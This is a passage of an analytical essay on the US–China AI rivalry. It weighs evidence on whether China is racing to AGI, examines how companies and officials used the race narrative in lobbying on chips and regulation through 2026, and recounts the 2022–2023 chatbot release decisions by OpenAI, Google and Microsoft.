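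But the plan was about an industry. Its targets for 2030 included a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The headline goal doesn't name a country to beat. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes the plan as a programme "to overtake the United States". That is a fair inference, since China can't become the main centre without passing whichever country holds that place, but it turns a statement about China's position into one about a rival.

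In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against the risks. Translators usually render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", which would mean that China's leaders endorsed developing AGI. But it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover any chatbot.

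Since then, Beijing has mostly stressed the use of AI throughout the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China's top leaders have yet to make AGI a national priority, and that most influential policy advisers doubt it is imminent, seeing current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leaders want AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so the government has arranged supplies of computing power and data for firms of all sizes. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for its "AI+" initiative: more than 70 percent of the country should be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Because these targets are for adoption, China could meet them with models a year behind the best.

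The advisers' doubts date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved so much since then that some of them may have changed their minds. The emphasis on adoption is better evidence because it appears in instructions that officials have to carry out. According to Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, when Xi Jinping urged the government in 2025 to mobilize national resources for AI, he wanted them used to speed up its application across the economy.

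Mobilizing a country to use a technology is still a form of competition. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, describes the two countries as "locked in a modern-day space race over AI", and says both governments regard leadership in AI as central to economic strength, military power and global influence. She and Ó hÉigeartaigh mostly agree about what Beijing is doing but differ over whether "race" is the right word for it. That depends on whether the word means a race to AGI or a race to benefit from AI.

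### Money, chips and the gap

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke put the combined investment of the leading AGI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. In February 2025 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, roughly $18 billion a year. A month earlier Microsoft had put its AI data-centre spending at about $80 billion for a single year. Public money narrows the difference somewhat. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese government announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics combined.

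Low spending would be good evidence that China isn't racing if China could easily have spent more. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the American ban on advanced chips was. A company that can't buy the chips it wants may spend little however much it wants to win. Chris Hyams's figure of 5 percent for the Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity has the same weakness. It also leaves out any chips they rent in other countries. American officials evidently think this matters, because on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

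Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A gap of this size doesn't show what China wants, because a country content to copy the leader cheaply and a country developing AI as fast as its chip supply allowed would both trail by some months.

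The copying view was common in 2024, but *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that November, includes a podcast account that conflicts with it. The speaker had met investors and technologists in Beijing and found "quiet confidence" that China wouldn't fall far behind in the race for AGI. He said China had national plans to build the data centres and make the chips at home. This is hearsay from people with reasons to sound confident. The account is also compatible with the adoption policy, since factories and hospitals that use AI need data centres too.

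The best evidence of Chinese ambition to reach AGI comes from companies, and at least two leading firms say they have the same goal as OpenAI. In the same 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further, calling AGI only a starting point on a path that ends in superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial reason to predict high demand for it, but many American executives whose AGI talk people take seriously have similar commercial reasons.

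China also has a military motive for developing AI. Its 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, an openly released model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. That is good evidence of military competition, but an army that adapts a free foreign model wants something useful soon, and it doesn't need to be first to AGI to get it.

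### Why the evidence is hard to read

Beijing can gain by denying a race. If China isn't racing, American export controls look like aggression, and countries that dislike being asked to choose a side may prefer to deal with China. A state that is behind also benefits when the leader slows down, so it may call for caution whether or not it fears AI. Claims of a race are useful to Washington because they help justify budgets, chip controls and light regulation. American companies have also cited China in their lobbying.

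If China's government denied racing to AGI, the denial would be weak evidence, because a government that was racing would probably deny it too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China's government is racing. Suppose also that a government that wasn't racing would always deny it, and one that was would deny it 90 percent of the time. The denial should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 47 percent.

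The observer can learn more from China's conduct. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms release many of their best models openly, so that anyone can download them, and the government has encouraged this. If a racing government would allow open releases one time in five, and a government that wasn't racing would allow them four times in five, the observer's estimate that China is racing should fall from 50 percent to 20. These figures are invented, and one in five may be too low. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that open models win China goodwill and give it an advantage when foreign projects build on them, and a racing government that was behind might want those benefits too. If such a government would allow open releases three times in five, the estimate falls only to 43 percent.

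China's public debate is also a poor guide, because the state censors it. Wang mentions a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. But she attributes much of the lack of public criticism to state control rather than consent. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that surveillance and a proposed national cyber identity system would expand state power, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". A Chinese scholar who believed that the government was rushing recklessly towards AGI would risk similar treatment by publishing that view.

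This weakens the case that China isn't racing, because part of that case rests on statements by Chinese advisers and articles in party journals. Published documents are still good evidence that China wants to spread AI through its economy, because an order to do so has to be public for thousands of local officials, banks and firms to act on it. They are much weaker evidence that China doesn't also have a small, secret AGI project.

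The same caution applies to Chinese figures who reject the race story. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, wrote in Time in August 2025 that Americans were using the false belief that China doesn't care about AI safety as an excuse for their own reckless race. He cited evidence that foreigners can check, such as Chinese safety rules and research. Premier Li Qiang, speaking in Shanghai that July, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, which suggests a concern about China being shut out more than a race. Tse's argument is stronger evidence than Li's phrase, but neither man could easily have said in public that his government was racing.

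The companies' talk of AGI is also weak evidence of the state's aims. Wang argues that Chinese founders leave the largest questions about AI to the state, having seen what happens to businessmen who look too independent. The government barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and eventually blocked the deal. DeepSeek and Alibaba can presumably pursue AGI only as long as Beijing tolerates it, but that doesn't mean Beijing is directing them to. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the current AGI race is between American companies.

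Beijing's control over its companies should also worry the critics of race rhetoric. If Xi decided that China had to reach AGI first, he could probably pool the chips and researchers of several firms faster than any American president could. An American official may therefore accept that China isn't racing and still fear how quickly it could start. Rendall and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same possibility. They think China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe it already is.

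Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as a racer either. They note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the United States must win a race against China. They also don't see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, although there are small steps in that direction. For example, Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained.

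### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails", which Wang counts among the summit's few concrete results. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's statement, however, called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

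That difference may only reflect a translator's or publicist's choice, but it fits the other evidence that American officials talk about a finish line more readily than Chinese officials do.

On 19 November Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Three days earlier Washington had issued its rules on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. He had said similar things in July. At the summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

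BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. BigGo mostly compiles other outlets' news, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is right, the leaders agreed in May to cooperate on guardrails and in November to establish some. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and expects both sides to start with something easy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

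The talks are evidence against one version of the race argument, which holds that China refuses to discuss the dangers of AI and that an American offer would be wasted. Xi has also publicly asked for coordination several times. The talks are much weaker evidence that China isn't racing, because a racing government gives up almost nothing by discussing accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their emergency hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. Wang adds that Beijing's idea of AI safety includes ideological control and regime security, so both leaders could sincerely endorse "guardrails" and mean different things.

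The chip rules are stronger evidence of rivalry than the talks are against it, because the rules impose real costs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the rules to test the limits of the détente. The rules show that Washington wants to hold China back, but it could want that whether or not China is racing. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, and Americans who later see new Chinese chip factories may take them for proof that China was racing all along.

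### What would settle it

The clearest proof that China is racing would be a state-run crash programme. The government would take chips from companies that were using them to serve customers and concentrate them in one or two laboratories, which would stop releasing their models. Well-known researchers would also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the United States was building an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American AI project would be hard to hide because of the electricity, chips and people involved, and the same applies to a Chinese one. Several years without any of these signs would therefore be fair evidence against a large programme, though a small one might escape notice.

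Evidence on the other side would be an offer by either government to cap the size of its largest training runs and let foreign inspectors into its data centres to check. A government determined to reach AGI first would be giving up what it wanted most, while one that cared mainly about factories and exports would lose little, so the offer would distinguish the two in a way that speeches can't. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a cap would hold in the long run, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. But even a short-lived cap would show what the government that accepted it was after.

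A refusal would be harder to interpret. Beijing might turn inspectors away because it was racing, or because its army and censors used the same data centres. Washington would also have military secrets to protect, and Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that he would refuse too. So far neither government has accepted a verified limit on the AI it builds, and neither is publicly known to be running a crash programme to reach AGI.

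## Who promoted the race narrative and what it achieved

The evidence that China is racing to AGI is mixed, yet many Americans assert with great confidence that it is. Critics' explanation is that the story is profitable. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the fusion of economic and security goals in the US–China arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, tries to document this. Liu summarized the paper for Transformer, a publication that Hashim edits.

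Liu compares what companies, officials and research bodies said about China from 2017 into 2026 with what they were asking for, including chip export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded two of the research centres that Liu credits with shaping President Biden's chip policy.

This kind of history shows people's motives for promoting the race narrative better than its effects, since a lobbyist can ask for something a government has already decided to do. Dates help separate motive from effect, as do cases in which people warned about China and didn't get what they wanted.

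### Contracts and controls, 2018 to 2022

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the US Senate after Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of the site's users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind them. According to Abiri, his prepared notes added that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court China's government. His warning didn't protect Facebook from antitrust action for long. The Federal Trade Commission sued to break up the company in 2020, but lost the case five years later.

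Military suppliers had more success, or at least better timing. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for many armed forces, argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, the year before Wang testified, so his warning can't have won it. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. (This is presumably a narrower count than the $5 billion that Scharre cited for 2020.) But the department already wanted to work with technology companies and needed little persuading. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, had urged them to work with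 the military, citing China's ambitions.

Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete with China. Many of its members came from the industry. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, far more than the department later requested, and for closer ties with commercial AI companies. Both would have brought money to the industry. But it also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking machines, which would take customers away from American manufacturers.

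In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Liu relates that WIRED traced much of the work on these controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Biden's officials seem to have believed what they said about China. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who found them "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. Officials who didn't believe it would have had less reason to say it in private, although talking to reporters is only partly private.

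The controls affected both sides. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes higher costs and more uncertainty for Chinese developers, who adapted by using chips the rules allowed and building models that needed less computing power. In May 2025 the American chipmaker Nvidia said that new restrictions would cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

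Companies' views of chip export controls mostly follow their interests. Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and a trade body representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models and sells no chips, wants them tighter. This pattern is weak evidence for the critics' charge, because self-interest could have explained the opposite pattern nearly as well. If Anthropic had opposed the controls, a sceptic could have said it wanted friendlier relations with Nvidia, its supplier.

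### What the companies asked for in 2025

In Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, speakers also cited China's regulation as an example to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes those hearings, quotes one who wanted to "caution us against adopting regulations that China has put in place". So China appeared both as a rival that American rules would help and as a regulator too heavy-handed to copy. The two ideas are compatible, since in July 2023 Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. Still, an audience that hears both ideas may conclude that any American rule would be a mistake.

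In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than thirty times and, by Liu's reading, invoked it in every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance, but used the rivalry partly to argue that federal agencies should be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

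The rivalry with China justifies some of these requests better than others. If Chinese labs can train on any book and American labs can't, the American labs are at a disadvantage, so OpenAI's argument about copyright has some merit. But Congress could remove that disadvantage and still make companies pay authors, for instance through a compulsory licence. Competition with China is a reason to give the labs access to the books, but it is irrelevant to who should pay for them.

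The Action Plan of July 2025 gave the companies much of what they wanted. It proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data-centre projects, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government. This doesn't show that the submissions worked, because the administration had chosen its direction before it read them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase that Google quoted with approval in its March submission.

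David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. R1 came out the day Trump revoked the order, so it is very unlikely to have been a reason for his decision.

The companies may have had their influence earlier. Liu notes that several of Trump's AI officials came from venture capital or AI firms, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others each gave $1 million to his inauguration. These ties make it plausible that the industry shaped the policy, but they don't show that the argument about China was decisive, because officials tend to listen to donors and former colleagues whatever they argue.

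### The fight over state laws

Supporters of lighter regulation used the race narrative most heavily against regulation by American states, with uneven results. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

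In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Lawfare quotes a trade association's leader who called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Despite its supporters' money and repeated warnings about China, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", voted with the majority.

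The administration pursued the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws that set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). Another law firm, Pillsbury (2026), reports that the department has joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Meanwhile, New York and California have passed laws on frontier models.

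### The order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on the oversight of advanced AI, a few hours before a ceremony that company chief executives were due to attend. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and explained that he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) repeats a Semafor report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay.

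The draft was fairly mild. According to press reports collected in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), developers would voluntarily have given the government their models 14 to 90 days before release. Agencies would have used the time to look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical systems. Officials had become alarmed about these after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A company that thought the review would make it lose the race could have declined, though one that sells to the government might not have felt free to refuse.

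Trump signed an order on 2 June that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as "nearly identical" to the shelved draft. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR Group found two notable differences between the texts. The commerce secretary gained a role, and the government's period of access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The law firm Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the signed order disclaims any power to require licences.

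The appeal to China, together with whatever pressure Musk and the others applied, delayed the order by twelve days and cut access by up to sixty days. The administration still issued the order because it feared cyberattacks more than losing ground. Taft counts it as the first order to give the federal government a role in assessing the security risks of advanced models.

### Whether deregulation buys security

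Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that the rivalry exists but questions whether weaker rules would help to win it. He treats the Regulation Sacrifice as a bargain in which a state drops oversight now and expects to fix any problems once it is safely ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by being first exceeds the new dangers of hurried, lightly supervised AI. He thinks none of these is true.

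To show that leads don't last, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models' answers. By February 2025 the American lead was 1.7 percent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the convergence to the falling cost of computing, the open release of models, and researchers who take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

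The test scores probably exaggerate the convergence, because the gap between two models has to shrink as both approach full marks, even if one is improving much faster. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by an average of seven months avoids this problem and still supports Abiri's view that leads last for months rather than decades. But Abiri concedes that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects.

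Abiri's claim that rules slow development only slightly rests partly on research finding that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is loose, because emission limits created customers for cleaner cars, while a safety review creates no obvious new product. The two versions of the 2026 order give a more direct idea of the delay. The 30 days that the signed order allows are about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and the 90 days in the shelved draft would have been a little under half. But a developer can train its next model during a review, and Chinese labs that learn by distilling American models would have to wait that much longer for them.

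Abiri's best examples are safeguards that a government could require during a race without slowing AI developers at all, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the materials for a dangerous virus. He argues that because AI capabilities spread quickly, a country that drops such protections soon faces adversaries with the same dangerous tools. When every country does this, all of them end up less safe, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

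Abiri makes his task too easy by defining the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that a month of extra speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk, a view few people express. He himself records that Sam Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Altman's position allows for some rules, so a critic has to show how much each rule would slow developers and what harm it would prevent.

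### Selling chips to the rival

The administration's decision to allow chip sales to China undermines the race narrative more than anything its critics have written. Officials cite competition with China when they resist safety rules, yet they have let Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions.

David Sacks replies that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", not by withholding chips. He would rather Chinese AI ran on American chips than give China every reason to make its own. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that "poorly communicated export controls" have led other countries to replace American suppliers with local ones. Phenomenal World (2025) suggests a commercial motive, since American technology businesses had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls. But it agrees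 with Sacks that Biden's restrictions may have spurred Chinese innovation at least as much as they contained it.

Sacks's position is coherent, since selling to the other side's companies is natural if AI is a contest for customers, as civil aviation is. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". But a contest for customers is a poor reason to do without safety rules. A drug company can't skip clinical trials because a Swiss competitor is ahead. The case for deregulation depends on a much larger prize. Foreign Affairs describes the administration as treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", and anyone who sees AI that way has good reason not to export the chips.

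If the decisive stage of the AI race is many years away, selling China older chips now might keep its chip industry weak and leave America further ahead by then. But people who expect the decisive stage to be that distant can also spare a few weeks for safety reviews.

Defenders could also say that the mixture of policies reflects compromise between officials who disagree about AGI, not hypocrisy. That is probably true, and the November 2026 rules on remote access to chips suggest that people inside the government still disagree. But the two policies still rely on different ideas of what the race is for.

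### Useful and true

A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, so it helps to look at what people who don't build AI say. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, both limited only by money and physics. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks Washington has built its strategy on an incomplete understanding but accepts that the competition with China is real. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one participant said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race", but he denied that competition drives most American policy and thought Americans overuse the idea of a race because it is simple.

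People have also used the narrative to argue for restricting companies, most clearly in the case of export controls, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a week before Trump called off his signing ceremony, argues that the United States must stay ahead of China's government because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale. This argument supports withholding chips from China, but it doesn't justify withholding models from government testers.

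By the summer of 2026, much of the industry was trying to warn of AI's dangers and of China's progress at once. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that the first warning supports slowing down together and the second supports speeding up alone, and that many of the leading players "want to believe both at the same time".

Amodei had used the second argument himself in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a pause in American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By September 2026 he, Altman and leaders at Google were supporting a coordinated slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump refused because he sees AI as a key contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving.

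## How release decisions shaped the competition of 2022–2023

When Dario Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, the public contest between American chatbots was less than eight months old. A few executives had started it by deciding when to release their products and how heavily to promote them. The effects of these decisions are easier to check than those of lobbying, because releases and rivals' reactions to them have dates.

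### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

By the autumn of 2022 several companies had chatbots that could hold a fluent conversation, but most kept them from the public. Google presented one called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the technology, but executives refused because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. That month DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, described a chatbot called Sparrow but did not release it.

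Google had commercial reasons for caution as well. Android Authority notes that a chatbot might have reduced its advertising income, since Google earns money when people click on links, and a chatbot that answers their questions gives them fewer links to click. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees in December 2022 that a wrong answer would hurt the company's reputation more than a small start-up's. Google's restraint is therefore poor evidence that it put safety ahead of profit, because for years caution served both.

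Meta's experience also discouraged others. Meta left its chatbot BlenderBot online after the chatbot made racist comments in August 2022. In November the company withdrew Galactica, a model meant to summarize scientific research, after three days of criticism for inaccurate and biased results. An executive at a large company could reasonably have concluded that an early release would do more to embarrass the company than to attract customers.

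Anthropic gave a different reason for waiting, saying it didn't want to speed up the development of AI capabilities. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and could begin within a decade. The company had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

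Anthropic published this explanation on 8 March 2023, six days before it launched Claude, so it was also explaining why it had stopped waiting. Money may have influenced both the decision to wait and the decision to launch. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, which made it easier to go without customers for a while. Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Still, Anthropic had a chatbot good enough to sell and held it back for months, though no law or agreement required it to.

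### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the company announced it with only a blog post and one tweet from Altman, and worried that it would be a dud. OpenAI said at the time that it was releasing ChatGPT to collect users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Altman and his managers made the decision without OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, a board member and a researcher at CSET, later said that she and the other directors learned about the release on Twitter.

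Later reporting adds another motive. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* summarizes part of a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who says that competitive pressure and rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to decide hastily to put a chat window on GPT-3.5, a model it already had. If Hao is right, rumours about Claude hastened the competition even though Anthropic had held Claude back partly to avoid that. Only a small group could use Claude at the time, so OpenAI wasn't losing customers to it. OpenAI was acting on a guess about what a rival would do next. Two players in an assurance game can end up racing for the same reason, before either has done anything to the other.

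OpenAI had at least three other options. It could have kept GPT-3.5 available only to developers, who were already using it in their own products. It could have opened the chat window to a limited group of testers, or waited for GPT-4, a stronger model it had been preparing since August. As far as anyone at OpenAI knew, none of these would have meant giving up much. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees not directly involved in the launch, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it.

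OpenAI's staff expected the product to attract little interest, so it is hard to accuse the company of trying to start a race. But the company also can't use public demand as an excuse for the launch, because nobody there knew how large the demand was. The only documented competitive pressure before the launch is the rumour about Anthropic.

### The code red and the dance

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz (2022), in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) attributes this to fear that ChatGPT would become an alternative to Google Search. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved teams from existing projects to AI products. In January, The New York Times (2023) reported that he had also brought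 back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and that the company planned to present more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google also created a "green lane" through its internal review so that it could release products sooner.

The phrase "code red" made a strategic choice sound like an emergency. Google still handled about nine in ten of the world's searches, and the threat to its business was a forecast. Pichai could have assigned more people to chatbots and left the review process as it was. Google's executives might reply that by the time a forecast like this comes true, it's too late to act on it. That is a fair argument for early hiring and investment, but a weaker one for a faster safety review, because Google could have lost some users during a slower review and still had time to win them back.

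Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, moved next. On 7 February 2023 it presented a version of its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Bass (2023) described Bing as little used and wrote that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. That week Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He hoped that Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." *Shots Fired Between Tech Behemoths in the AI Dance Battle* quotes him at greater length, saying he had been at it for 20 years and had been waiting for this.

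Of the executives' statements from those months, Nadella's is the hardest to read as a report of necessity. Microsoft was one of the world's most profitable companies, and Google hadn't threatened it. Bing had few users to lose if the chatbot went wrong and many to gain if it went right. Nadella was therefore in the same position as the trailing state in the KU Leuven model, which gambles because it is behind. In long conversations the chatbot soon produced insults and declarations of love, and on 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reports that Nadella later attributed his challenge to "exuberance". Bing remained a small competitor, which fits Katja Grace's suggestion that people in a race may misjudge what they stand to gain.

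A defender of Microsoft could say that this was ordinary business. Search had lacked a serious challenger for years, and regulators usually welcome a company that attacks a near-monopoly. The critics therefore have to object to how little Microsoft tested the system rather than to the competition itself, and the five-exchange limit suggests that the testing was insufficient.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event, but gave it only to selected testers. A promotional example contained a false claim about the James Webb space telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Investors may have been objecting to a rushed announcement, or they may have taken the error as a sign that Google was behind and needed to move faster. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain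 on 21 March. According to OnMSFT, Pichai later told Wired that Google's technology had needed to mature before it went into products, and that the company was "still being deliberate where we need to be".

On 20 April Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. He said the merger would speed up Google's progress in AI. The two laboratories had worked separately since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and he could have kept them separate. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, took charge of the new laboratory, although he had told Time in January that he was against moving fast and breaking things.

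### What OpenAI asked its forecasters

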